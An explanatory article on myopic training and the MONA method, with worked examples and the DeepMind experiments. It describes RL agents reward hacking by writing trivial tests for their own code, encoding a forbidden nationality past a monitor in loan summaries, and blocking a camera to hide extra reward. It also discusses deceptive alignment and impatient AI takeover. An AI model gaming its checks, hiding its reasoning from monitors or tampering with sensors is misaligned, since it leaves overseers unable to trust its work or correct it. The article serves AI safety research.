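# Myopic training as an AI safety measure and the risk of impatient takeover

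## What myopic training is, and why an AI's patience matters

Myopic training is a proposed safety measure for artificial intelligence (AI) in which developers reward a system only for the immediate or near-term results of each action. The usual methods also give an action credit for results that arrive much later, so a capable system could learn long schemes that earn high scores while doing something its overseers would reject if they understood it. If an early action never earns credit for results many steps later, training gives the system no incentive to learn such schemes. The best-developed version is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, which combines short-sighted training with an overseer's forecast of each action's long-run usefulness. But short-sightedness may also be dangerous, since an AI that gives little weight to the future has less reason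 to hold back from a rash act.

### How an action gets credit for later rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The system, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a web browser or a conversation. A scoring process returns a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal settings so that the kinds of action that went with high rewards become more likely. Each action is a step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the agent could take into account, so a step may be as small as one request to a web server or as large as a whole turn in a dialogue. An episode is the set of steps whose rewards the algorithm counts together, such as one game of chess or one programming task from the request to the finished code.

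Good actions often pay late. The reward for winning at chess comes with the last move, yet the move that decided the game may lie twenty moves back. RL deals with this by judging each action on its *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, each one shrunk according to its delay. Write r₁ for the reward at the present step, r₂ for the reward at the next step and so on, and γ (gamma) for the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Then:

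return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³·r₄ + …

With a discount factor of 1, a reward ten steps away counts in full. At 0.9 it counts for about a third of its value, and at 0 it counts for nothing.

Suppose an AI runs a small warehouse for three steps. It can pack orders at every step and earn 3 each time. Or it can spend the first step rearranging the shelves, which earns only 1 but makes packing faster, so the next two steps earn 4 and 8.

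| Discount factor | Rearrange first (1, 4, 8) | Pack from the start (3, 3, 3) | First action with the higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | Rearrange |
| 0.5 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 | Pack |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Pack |

The rows describe the same warehouse and differ only in the discount factor. At 1, training reinforces rearranging the shelves. At 0.5, it narrowly favours packing (the switch comes at about 0.54). At 0, later rewards don't count, so rearranging is simply a loss. This bottom row is the purest form of myopic optimization, and computer scientists call the resulting behaviour "greedy".

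Developers can also shorten the horizon with a cut-off, so that the algorithm counts the next few rewards and ignores any later ones. The number of steps it counts is the optimization horizon. If the warehouse algorithm counted only the first two rewards, both in full, rearranging would score 5 and packing 6. A discount factor still lets a large enough distant reward change the result. With a discount factor of 0.5, rearranging would have won if its third reward had been 10 instead of 8. Under a two-step cut-off, the third reward has no effect, however large it is.

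### Reward hacks in one step and in several

In the warehouse, myopia only makes the agent pass up a good investment. It is proposed as a safety measure because scores are often wrong. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it, and Farquhar and colleagues divide it into two kinds.

A single-step reward hack is one undesired action that earns high reward. For example, a mechanic whose pay depends on customer ratings might tell a driver that worn brakes are fine because the driver hopes to hear it. Sycophancy in chatbots, the habit of telling users what they would like to be true, is a close equivalent. A multi-step reward hack is an undesired strategy that earns high reward only through two or more steps, each necessary and none enough alone. For example, a cleaner who earns a fee for every stain removed might spill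 coffee on the carpet in the evening and scrub it out the next morning. The spill earns nothing by itself, but without it there would be no stain to remove.

Discounting can remove the incentive to spill the coffee, but not the mechanic's incentive to lie. Suppose removing the stain earns a reward of 5 and spilling the coffee earns 0. If an AI cleaner learns by ordinary RL with a discount factor of 1, the spill has a return of 5, and training makes spilling more likely. With a discount factor of 0, the spill has a return of 0, no better than leaving the carpet alone. The mechanic's lie is rewarded immediately, so discounting doesn't reduce that reward. Myopic optimization therefore doesn't prevent the lie, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that developers would need other methods for single-step hacks.

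The exchange is therefore worth making only if one bad action is easier to catch than a long scheme. There are good reasons to think it usually is. An overseer who checks the cleaner step by step sees an accident and then a clean carpet, neither of which looks like misconduct. The number of possible schemes also grows quickly with length. With ten options at each step, six steps allow a million sequences. And an agent can take an early step that spoils the evidence the overseer will use to judge later ones.

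Farquhar and colleagues put most weight on RL's ability to find strategies no human understands. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players. They recognised it as brilliant only after the game had ended. Go has an exact definition of winning, so a baffling strategy that keeps winning must be a good one. When the reward only roughly approximates what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score might be a discovery, or it might have taken the agent into unfamiliar territory where the score is no longer a good guide to what people want. Overseers can't rely on being able to tell which. The usual remedy for reward hacks is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward so that it no longer encourages it, but this fails when overseers can't tell that the behaviour is bad.

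A single step is also hard to evaluate if it is very long or very consequential, so how well developers can judge steps depends heavily on how small they keep them. Researchers have done little to measure directly how reward hacking grows with the length of a task. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may exploit rewards more in longer tasks, through a chain of intermediate actions instead of a single shortcut, but it offers this as a reason for future work, not as a result.

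### Three things that go by the name of short-sightedness

Discussions of myopia mix up three properties that can occur separately. Imagine a salesman who earns a weekly commission, is saving for a house and knows that his firm will close on Friday. Someone who called him "short-term" could mean his pay scheme, his own aims or his prospects. The description fits his pay scheme and his prospects, but not his aims.

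For an AI, the counterpart of the pay scheme is the optimization horizon. It belongs to the training algorithm, and developers set it themselves.

Myopic optimization may or may not produce a myopic agent, meaning one that cares only about the near term. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, therefore distinguish "myopic training" from "myopic cognition", and admit that nobody has a precise account of the latter. The two can differ because rewards shape behaviour directly but aims only indirectly. Joe Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Scheming AIs* that RL makes highly rewarded actions more likely but leaves open what goals, if any, form inside the model. A model that earns reward for collecting gold coins might come to want gold coins, gold objects of any sort, or the reward itself. Carlsmith thinks it natural to expect goals somewhere near reward, since an agent with such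 goals scores well in training. But wanting high reward on the current episode is different from wanting high reward for all time, and training directly encourages only the first. He warns that people are too quick to infer the second from the first. The distinction matters for safety because an agent with aims beyond the episode, which Carlsmith calls a schemer if it seeks reward now merely as a means of gaining power later, may behave well in training for that reason alone.

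An AI that expects to lose its chance is in a similar position to the closing firm. *Can the AI afford to wait?* considers an AI in training that has long-term goals but doubts they will survive. Further training might alter them by accident. Its developers might alter them on purpose, or abandon the model because a rival's has overtaken it or because the company's board has dismissed the chief executive. The AI would have to weigh how fast its goals are likely to decay against how fast its chances of success are improving, and might decide to act early even though it is not myopic. If developers could convince it that nobody would ever retrain or replace it, it would lose that reason to hurry. The same assurance would make no difference to a myopic agent, because it does not care about the future.

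### Where the idea came from

The idea of judging single actions by an overseer's foresight goes back to Paul Christiano's *Approval-directed agents* (2014). Christiano imagined an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should rate actions by the consequences he expects, so any long-range planning reflects what Hugh can foresee. A chess-playing Arthur therefore makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano expected failures to be mild. He thought careless ratings from Hugh would make Arthur behave carelessly, but would not make it aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. He left open whether such an agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely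 powerful overseer, and he was unsure whether anyone could build an intelligent one without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it.

The word "myopia" entered the discussion in 2019 on the forum LessWrong. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the current question, without regard to long-term consequences. He was interested in deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so it can pursue other aims later. A model has a reason to do this only if it gains from cooperating now and defecting later, which a myopic agent does not. Hubinger added that myopia would not guarantee safety by itself. In the comments, Abram Demski objected that a system with a one-second horizon would still use up the world's resources in half a second if that served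 its goal for the remaining half second.

That autumn, Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) recorded that people working on the same cluster of ideas had been calling it "myopia", "stop-gradients" (after a technique that blocks one path of adjustment during training) and "directionality". His *Defining Myopia* (2019) attempts to formalize the idea by having every decision assign a weight to every reward. Under "absolute myopia", a decision gives weight only to its own immediate reward, and under "episodic myopia", to all rewards within the same episode. Under exponential discounting, the scheme in the formula above, the weights shrink by a constant factor with each step of delay. Demski proposed calling a scheme myopic when earlier and later decisions disagree about how to trade one reward against another. An agent that discounts at a constant rate is therefore impatient but not myopic, because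 its later decisions trade rewards at the same rate and it has no reason to abandon its plans. He later said that every definition so far, including his own, was too hasty, and writers still use the word loosely.

LessWrong's *Myopia* page lists an early criticism, Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* from July 2020, eight months before Xu and Hubinger's catalogue of unsolved problems. MONA followed in January 2025 with a worked-out training method and experiments. Later that year, *Corrigibility Transformation* used myopic optimization as part of a method for building agents that do not resist changes to their goals.

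### Hiding, waiting and gambling

An AI is misaligned when its aims conflict with those of the people responsible for it, and much of the concern about such systems assumes that they would be patient. A patient misaligned AI can behave well while it is weak, pass its tests, and wait until it is strong enough to be confident of seizing power. A short-sighted one has less reason to do this because, as *Open Problems with Myopia* notes, such deception means giving up reward now for more reward later. It may also have less use for power. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that a takeover helps an AI only if it has time to carry it out and use the results, so an AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer. But the prospect of better odds later is also part of the reason a patient AI would not try too soon. An AI that cares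 little about what it could win by waiting loses little, by its own standards, if it gambles now and fails. *Can the AI afford to wait?* raises a similar worry that AIs expecting to be replaced might attempt a takeover while they are still less capable than most scenarios assume. Humans might find such an attempt easier to defeat, though the post leaves open how they would then prevent further, better attempts.

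## A programmer that writes its own tests: how MONA works

Under MONA, the short-sighted warehouse AI can learn to rearrange the shelves after all, provided its overseer can see why faster packing later is worth a slow start. Farquhar and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. In one of their experiments, a language model writes the tests for its own code. This experiment shows both how MONA works and where its success is open to question.

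### From ordinary RL to MONA

The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its policy. It takes the current situation, or state, and returns an action. Ordinary RL looks for the policy that, in each state s₁, picks the action a₁ with the highest value of

r(s₁, a₁) + E[γ·r(s₂, a₂) + γ²·r(s₃, a₃) + …]

This is the return defined earlier, except that r(s₁, a₁) now specifies the action that earns the reward and the state it is taken in. The bracket contains the later rewards, and the E in front of it stands for "expected". Because the environment's response is uncertain, the algorithm averages over the possible continuations, assuming that the agent keeps following its policy.

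Myopic optimization drops the bracket and keeps only the immediate reward:

r(s₁, a₁)

MONA puts a forecast where the bracket was:

rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + rᴬ(s₁, a₁)

The term rᴵ is the instantaneous reward, which the environment supplies as before. The term rᴬ is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. Both the bracket and the approval concern the future, but the algorithm learns the bracket from what happened after the agent's actions in training, while the overseer decides on the approval without looking at what happened. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues call the first route "foresight-via-optimization" and the second "foresight-via-reward".

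The warehouse and carpet examples from the previous section show why it matters where the foresight comes from. The table assumes a discount factor of 1 and an overseer who forecasts the warehouse correctly but sees no merit in spilling coffee.

| Action | Reward now | Later rewards | Overseer's approval | Total under ordinary RL | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange the shelves | 1 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
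| Pack orders | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Spill coffee on the carpet | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Leave the carpet alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MONA keeps the good investment and stops rewarding the bad one. This works even if the overseer never uncovers the cleaner's scheme, because nobody asked to rate a coffee spill would think it a useful step towards a clean carpet. The forecasts can also be rough. Packing earns only 2 points more immediate reward than rearranging, so any overseer who rates rearranging more than 2 points higher will produce the right choice.

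Approval can come from a hand-written rule, from human ratings or from an AI that checks each action against written principles. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could even commission a research project to judge an action, since they can delay training until they have the answer. They rule out approval based on the action's real outcome, because that would reward multi-step hacks again.

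They also prove two results about how well a MONA agent can perform. If the approval matches the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds a best possible policy. If it matches the future reward that some human expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert in every state. It can do better than an imitator, which can only equal the expert, because at each step it picks the best next action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. Both results measure success by the reward the developers wrote down, so neither guarantees good behavior when that reward is wrong.

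### What the agent has reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues state their central safety claim as Theorem 3.1, using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have arrows from causes to effects, and mark the agent's decision and the rewards used to judge it. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. The agent has this incentive over anything on a path of arrows from its decision to one of those rewards.

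Under ordinary RL, arrows run from the cleaner's evening decision to the stained carpet, then to the carpet the next morning, and then to the fee for cleaning it. Because the fee counts toward the agent's reward, the agent has a reason to control everything along that path. More generally, the theorem shows that an ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward in the episode.

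Under MONA, the spill still causes the stain and the stain still brings in the fee. But training doesn't count the fee towards the reward for the spill, so this path gives the agent no incentive to spill. The agent has a control incentive only over the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval for that action.

Including approval is an important concession. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if a human rater supplies it, the agent has an incentive to make the rater believe the action will turn out well, whether or not it will. But the agent has no incentive to use its current action to make the rater easier to fool later.

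The proof is only a few lines long because the result follows almost directly from the arrows in the diagram. Its value therefore depends on whether a real training process matches the diagram. The theorem also concerns incentives, and an agent can do harmful things that training gave it no incentive to do. An action that scores well for innocent reasons may also be the first move of a hack that gets high reward, which the agent can then complete. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the role of luck with a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than hacks an agent finds by optimizing for them, because outcomes that look good but are bad are hard to reach by chance. This argument is persuasive for long schemes but weaker for two-move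 schemes, which an agent could easily stumble on.

### The coding experiment

The test-writing experiment has two steps. It represents a situation where developers can't fully check an AI's work and rely on the AI for part of the checking.

The agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the first step, it reads a programming problem in ordinary English, such as deciding whether a triangle with three given sides is isosceles, and writes ten tests. Each test pairs an input with the output a correct program should return. In the second step, the agent uses the problem and its own tests to write the program.

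A separate copy of the same model, which stays unchanged during training, scores the tests. This rater checks whether each test has a valid input and a correct expected output. A test gets 1 point for meeting both conditions, 0.3 for meeting one and 0 for meeting neither, and the rater averages the results. For a program that adds two numbers, a test with inputs −1 and 2 and an expected output of −1 would get 0.3. The rater's instructions do not include checking whether the tests cover the problem well. Minor score adjustments for the number of tests and their formatting had little effect on training.

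The program's score is the fraction of the agent's own tests it passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. Typical answers lose between 0.2 and 1.0 to this length penalty, although Farquhar and colleagues call it small. A loss of 1.0 cancels the reward for passing every test.

The test score also counts for only a tenth as much as the program score. If later rewards count in full, improving the tests from worthless to perfect earns the agent no more reward than passing one extra test out of ten. An ordinary RL agent therefore has a strong incentive to write tests that its program can easily pass.

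Farquhar and colleagues trained one set of agents with ordinary RL and another with MONA, using ten random seeds for each method. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, so ten seeds show whether a result recurs. Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary RL passed credit for the program back to the test-writing step, while MONA judged the tests by the test score alone. The problems came from a public collection of basic Python exercises. Many were ambiguous or had faulty tests, so the researchers rewrote and extended the collection. Of the resulting 1,149 problems, they set 500 aside for evaluation. Each problem also had reliable tests that the agents never saw.

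The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Gemini had already had so much training on similar problems that further RL would not have improved it, so the instruction lowered its starting level to leave room for improvement. Farquhar and colleagues report that without the instruction, ordinary RL still learned the hack and MONA still avoided it, though the MONA agent learned nothing new. This suggests that the model did not cheat only because it was told to write bad code. The researchers also warn that the instruction probably changed what the agents tried during training in ways that are hard to identify.

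At first the agents wrote tests that were mostly correct but narrow, and programs with obvious mistakes. One program that was supposed to return the smaller of two numbers returned the larger. After 300 to 400 rounds of training, both kinds of agent were writing better code, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem asked for a program that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary RL agent tested it only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences, single letters and a blank space.

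By about 500 rounds, the ordinary RL agent was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came back as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The test is correct, but because the list is already in order, a program that returns its input unchanged will pass, and the agent wrote that program. Later in training, it settled on an even simpler method, repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always gave the same answer. The MONA agent instead used Python's built-in sorting function.

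The ordinary RL agents scored higher than the MONA agents on the measured reward but lower on the reliable tests, which neither had seen. Choosing an agent by its training score alone would therefore have meant picking the worse programmer. Farquhar and colleagues also confirmed that the MONA agents had tried the cheating strategy during training, so they didn't avoid it merely because they had never encountered it.

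MONA still allowed a single-step hack. In the second step, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem, and some agents did. The length penalty discouraged this, because a long list of special cases takes many characters. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the penalty probably also strengthened the incentive for the multi-step hack, since trivial tests permit very short programs.

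### Why the MONA agent wrote good tests

This result is puzzling because ten copies of a trivial test are all valid and correct, so they deserve full marks by the rater's stated criteria. MONA removes the incentive to write them, but it doesn't obviously create an incentive to write anything better. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, about this.

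Lindner gave two reasons why the MONA agent avoided trivial tests. The first was that a language model doesn't naturally write the same test ten times, and if MONA rewards trivial and thorough tests equally, training doesn't push the model away from its usual habits. The second, which he considered the main reason, was that the rater probably gave somewhat higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team did not run a version scored on correctness alone.

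He defended the arrangement as realistic, because a human overseer might not be able to say exactly what makes a good set of tests but would find ten identical ones strange and mark them down. That is fair, and the rater's preference can't explain the whole result, because the ordinary RL agents had the same rater and still cheated. Any marks they lost on the tests were small compared with the marks they gained on the program. MONA removed the larger gain, so a slight preference for good tests was enough to determine which tests the agent wrote.

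The experiment suggests that whether MONA prevents a hack depends on how the overseer rates the hack's first step. If the overseer rates that step even slightly below honest work, MONA can train the agent to work honestly where ordinary RL would still teach the hack. If the overseer rates the two equally, the outcome depends on the agent's existing habits. If the overseer prefers the first step of the hack, MONA will teach the agent to take it.

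### Ngo's objection

In his 2020 essay, Richard Ngo objected that overseers would often approve of the first move. He reasoned that to train an agent that is useful over long periods, an overseer must score actions by their long-run effects. An agent that is good at winning this approval must then work out those effects too. It may end up planning as far ahead as an ordinary RL agent, because planning is how it predicts which actions will score well.

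There is a precise version of this point. Write M(s, a) for the total score a myopic agent receives for action a in state s, and define a new reward as

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ·(the highest M available in the next state)

Ordinary RL with reward R favours exactly the same actions as myopic training with M. In the warehouse, rearranging the shelves has a total score of 13 under MONA, and the best total available at the next step is 12. With a discount factor of 1, R is therefore 13 − 12 = 1, the same reward that rearranging the shelves originally earned. Every myopic scheme has a counterpart in ordinary RL, and Ngo concluded that shortening the horizon does not by itself provide safety.

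The first of the two results about MONA's abilities supports the same conclusion. Suppose the carpet cleaner's overseer can forecast rewards perfectly and approves of whatever will raise them. The overseer foresees the fee of 5 and gives the spill an approval of 5, so the MONA agent learns to spill coffee just as the ordinary one did. Filan made the general point to Lindner that the two methods are the same when approval equals the future reward that ordinary RL would have counted.

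Ngo's second objection concerns manipulation. Suppose an AI has to write a bestselling novel and receives approval one paragraph at a time, so that no single paragraph gives it room to manipulate anyone. It plans a book that contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to imagine where the book is heading. Either the imagined propaganda persuades the overseer, or the overseer doesn't recognize it as propaganda and sees only that the book will sell. In both cases the overseer gives the opening paragraph high approval, and training reinforces the first step of a plan to manipulate.

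An overseer might be unable to imagine later chapters vividly enough to be persuaded by them, but Ngo argued that such an overseer couldn't guide difficult work either. Someone supervising the construction of a rocket, for example, has to know which bolts it will need months later, or the agent will get no credit for making the right ones. Ngo thought that engineering plans generally require more precision than persuasion does. If so, an overseer who could forecast well enough to guide the rocket's construction could also foresee the propaganda clearly enough to be persuaded by it.

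### How much of the objection survives

Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the route to a disastrous multi-step hack might also look best to humans at every step. They also accept that an agent might form its own goals and use a single action to commit its later selves to them, a concern they trace largely to Ngo's essay. They claim only that RL under MONA gives no incentive for this, not that it can't happen.

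Replying to Filan, Lindner conceded that the policy with the highest possible score under MONA might still carry out a multi-step hack, but he argued that training doesn't jump straight to that policy. It starts with an existing model and makes many small changes, each of which has to raise the score. In his view, Ngo's novelist is already a schemer when the story begins. An agent that isn't one would have to become one through a series of half-formed attempts, which would usually seem odd to an overseer and earn less approval than ordinary good work.

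Filan then described a case in which the half-formed attempts are rewarded. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that would leave its overseer slightly woozy and contented. The overseer foresees giving the chemical a thumbs up, and so approves of it now. The next batch is a little stronger, and approval rises again. Lindner did not dispute this story on its own terms. He said the overseer had let the outcome influence the approval, by counting a future thumbs up as good without asking what had caused it.

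Filan and Lindner concluded that MONA is in danger when an overseer can predict a plan's impressive result but not the bad means behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee that a hack will earn high reward has no reason to approve its first step, and one who foresees the reward and understands the trick will refuse. Lindner thought a person who simply thinks an action through would be unlikely to foresee the result but miss the means. He agreed that this could happen with a prediction market, where some traders might spot that a scheme will earn high reward and bid up its price without saying why. Filan added the case of an AI that hands its task to a company or another program. An overseer may rightly expect the company to hit its target without knowing how. Lindner agreed that developers must avoid such approval, and said his team had no general method for doing so.

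Ngo's equivalence is mathematically sound, but it shows only that some reward exists that would make ordinary RL favour the same actions as a given approval scheme, not that developers would think of using it. They naturally write down something like the share of tests passed, and in the coding experiment ordinary RL learned to cheat with that reward. People may well make safer judgements when they ask whether an action is sensible than when they try to define a good result in advance.

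The argument about manipulation still holds, but more narrowly. Under ordinary RL, an agent can gain reward by deceiving its overseer next week. Under MONA, next week's deception can help the agent only through what the overseer imagines today, which makes it harder to pull off. Lindner observed that someone who sees a forecast of himself taking a drug and then approving of everything would be more suspicious than someone who has already taken it. It is an empirical question whether forecasts can be clear enough to guide hard engineering but still too vague to mislead the overseer. The coding experiment doesn't answer it, because its rater judged tests by their validity and correctness and never had to picture the program that would follow.

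Ngo's objection therefore applies most strongly to the systems that Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to control. A person overseeing a modest agent can approve only of what they understand, which limits both the agent's usefulness and its danger. Developers who want much more capable agents will be tempted to use stronger forecasters, such as markets, simulators or other AIs. These may predict results accurately long before anyone understands how the results come about.

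## A loan reviewer and a blocked camera: design choices that bring the hacks back

Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to review loan applications, and MONA kept it from using a fact that it should have ignored. When they changed only the source of the approval, to a forecast that drew on real results, the model used that fact after all. Their experiment with an agent that pushes boxes around a small grid under a camera shows that developers can also lose MONA's protection by counting rewards too many steps ahead.

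### Reviewing loans without nationality

Overseers often judge an AI by reading what it writes as it works. In the loan experiment, this writing looks fair, but the decision depends on information it seems to leave out.

The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash again, reads a $5,000 loan application that states the applicant's nationality, gender, age, income, expenses, occupation and education. In the first step, it summarizes the factors in the application that are relevant to the decision. In the second, it sees only that summary and answers "accept" or "reject". The developers want nationality to have no effect on the decision.

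Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications by computer and built a bias into them. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed the answer for a random 30% of applications. Finally, they made every applicant marked "accept" Welsh and every applicant marked "reject" English. As a result, the rewarded answer matches cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time.

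A correct decision earns 1 and an incorrect one −1. An agent that uses only cash flow averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, the best possible score without nationality, while one that uses nationality can average 1. An average well above 0.4 is therefore a sign that nationality has influenced the decisions.

A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, monitors the summaries. It rates each one from 0 to 10 for how much it discusses or alludes to nationality, and each point lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. As in the coding experiment, both training methods use the same rewards, but only ordinary RL passes credit for the decision back to the summary.

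The researchers trained agents with each method from five random seeds. Both kinds of agent learned to keep the penalty below 0.002. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the ordinary RL agents scored higher. Under ordinary RL, the summary still carried information about the applicant's nationality that the monitor did not detect.

The researchers confirmed this by giving each applicant the other nationality, leaving the rest of the application and the correct answer unchanged, and scoring the agents again. An agent that ignores nationality should do equally well on both versions. The MONA agents did, but the ordinary RL agents' rewards fell sharply.

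One accidental result is evidence against the idea that the monitor's penalty taught the agents to hide their use of nationality. The researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary RL agent still left it out of the summary and still used it in the decision. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before their training began. The loan experiments therefore show that a summary can satisfy a monitor while the decision depends on the forbidden fact, but they don't show that the monitor caused the problem.

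The researchers also tested whether the hack really took two steps by giving the agents' summaries to a frozen model and comparing its decisions with the agents' own. Early in training, the frozen model earned almost as much from the ordinary RL agents' summaries as the agents did, so the summaries accounted for nearly all of the reward. Later the gap widened, which suggests that the two steps had come to depend on each other. The hack seems to have started as a single-step hack and become a multi-step one.

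In a June 2025 interview, Filan asked David Lindner why the MONA agents wrote summaries good enough to base decisions on, when nothing in the monitor's penalty rewards a useful summary. Lindner answered that the applications contain only about five to ten relevant facts and the summary has no length limit, so the agent can repeat nearly everything. He expected performance to drop if the application were long and the summary short. Developers could then have the rater check that the summary covers all the relevant facts, which would still not encourage the agent to covertly include the applicant's nationality.

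Filan also wondered why nationality didn't leak into the summary by accident. Almost any detail of an application might slightly affect how a model words its summary, and MONA rewards the second step for exploiting any traces that remain. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak to find such traces, and that stronger training might find them. Such a leak is more likely here than in most settings, because the agent needs only one yes-or-no fact. MONA's clean result may therefore depend partly on the limits of the model and the training.

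### When another model finishes the job

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers have a reason to automate approval. One way is to have a different model finish the task and score the result. In the loan experiment, a frozen model can read the agent's summary and make the decision, and the score of that decision then serves as the approval for the summary. The agent's own later decision doesn't affect the summary's reward, so training no longer encourages the agent to cooperate with its later self.

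Farquhar and colleagues tried this, and the hack came back. When they swapped nationalities, the agents' rewards changed again. The frozen model had never learned to cooperate, but its decisions depended on the summary in ways that training could exploit. A summary that made it more likely to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones produced more correct decisions and so earned more approval.

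This approval is similar to the one used in the proof that MONA can outperform an expert, except that the frozen model replaces the expert. The proof guarantees a high measured reward, and in these data no agent can score above 0.4 without using nationality. The same feature that makes MONA effective can therefore make it unfair when the reward is wrong.

### Six sources of approval

The frozen model is one case on a spectrum. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to build approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. Approval depends more on what actually happens after the action with each step down the list.

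| Source of approval | Protection that remains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | An action earns approval only if it would help the overseer | Plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer must see why the action helps | Good plans whose value the overseer can't see |
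| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the prediction | The forecaster must understand the plan | The overseer's own grasp of why the plan works |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | Hacks that the overseer would almost never complete earn nothing | Protection against hacks that the overseer completes unknowingly |
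| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | Tricks that depend on features missing from the simulator earn nothing | Most of MONA's benefit |
| The AI finishes the task in reality, and approval repeats ordinary RL's calculation | None | All of MONA's benefit |

The most cautious option is too restrictive for most purposes. If a bank's loan officer had to know how to complete every plan before approving its first step, the agent could do little that the officer couldn't. Letting the officer judge the step's usefulness instead allows the agent to do more, because people can often recognize a good plan that they could not have devised. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second option to be the right choice in many cases, and they count the ratings in their main coding and loan experiments as examples of it.

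Stronger forecasters widen the range of plans but have to be trusted. In the loan experiment, for example, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary gives away nationality and bet on a high reward without saying why. Having the overseer finish the task has a similar weakness, since the agent can learn to nudge the overseer into completing a hack. The frozen loan reviewer, a model standing in for the overseer, is an example.

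Simulators offer weaker protection. Training in a simulated bank with no real customers can't reward a trick that depends on how real customers behave. But a perfect simulator would give the agent much the same incentives as ordinary RL. With an imperfect one, the developers could get the same protection by running ordinary RL inside it.

Developers can also let the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it. This may help the overseer understand why an unfamiliar step is good. But it also makes single-step hacks more likely, because a persuasive explanation can win approval for a bad step.

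The order of the list is a judgement that Farquhar and colleagues left for others to test in realistic settings. The list also leaves out who finishes the task, which matters a great deal in practice. A fixed decision-maker that reacts to hints about nationality is a dangerous source of approval, but the fixed policy in the camera experiment was a safe one because it would never complete the hack.

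### Two boxes, a hole and a camera

Experiments with long tasks were hard to run on language models, so Farquhar and colleagues built a small grid based on a toy problem that Stuart Armstrong described in 2015. In most versions the grid is four squares by four, with a hole in the bottom left corner. An agent moves around the grid and can push two boxes. A camera at the right end of the bottom row watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Otherwise the episode ends after 50 steps.

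The researchers want the agent to push one box into the hole, but the agent gets a reward of 1 for every box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. It can therefore block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first. If the honest route takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20, the agent gets 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 for the honest route and 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 for the hack. The camera represents any sensor that overseers rely on and an AI could tamper with.

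The researchers first computed an ideal policy from a reward that the agent never sees, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for every further box. They based their approval of each action on what the ideal policy would earn from that point. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because the ideal policy never pushes in a second box. Lindner told Filan that this was a form of cheating, since real developers would not have an ideal policy to consult.

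The grid also let the researchers vary how far ahead the training algorithm looks. Between MONA and ordinary RL lies what they call M-step myopia, which counts the real rewards of the next M steps and then relies on approval for everything after that. It looks for the policy with the highest value of

E[rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + γ·rᴵ(s₂, a₂) + … + γᴹ⁻¹·rᴵ(sₘ, aₘ) + rᴬ(sₘ, aₘ)]

where sₘ and aₘ are the state and action at step M. With M = 1 this is MONA, and with M equal to the length of the episode it is in effect ordinary RL. (The steps here follow the numbering in the experiments. The general formula that Farquhar and colleagues print runs slightly further ahead.)

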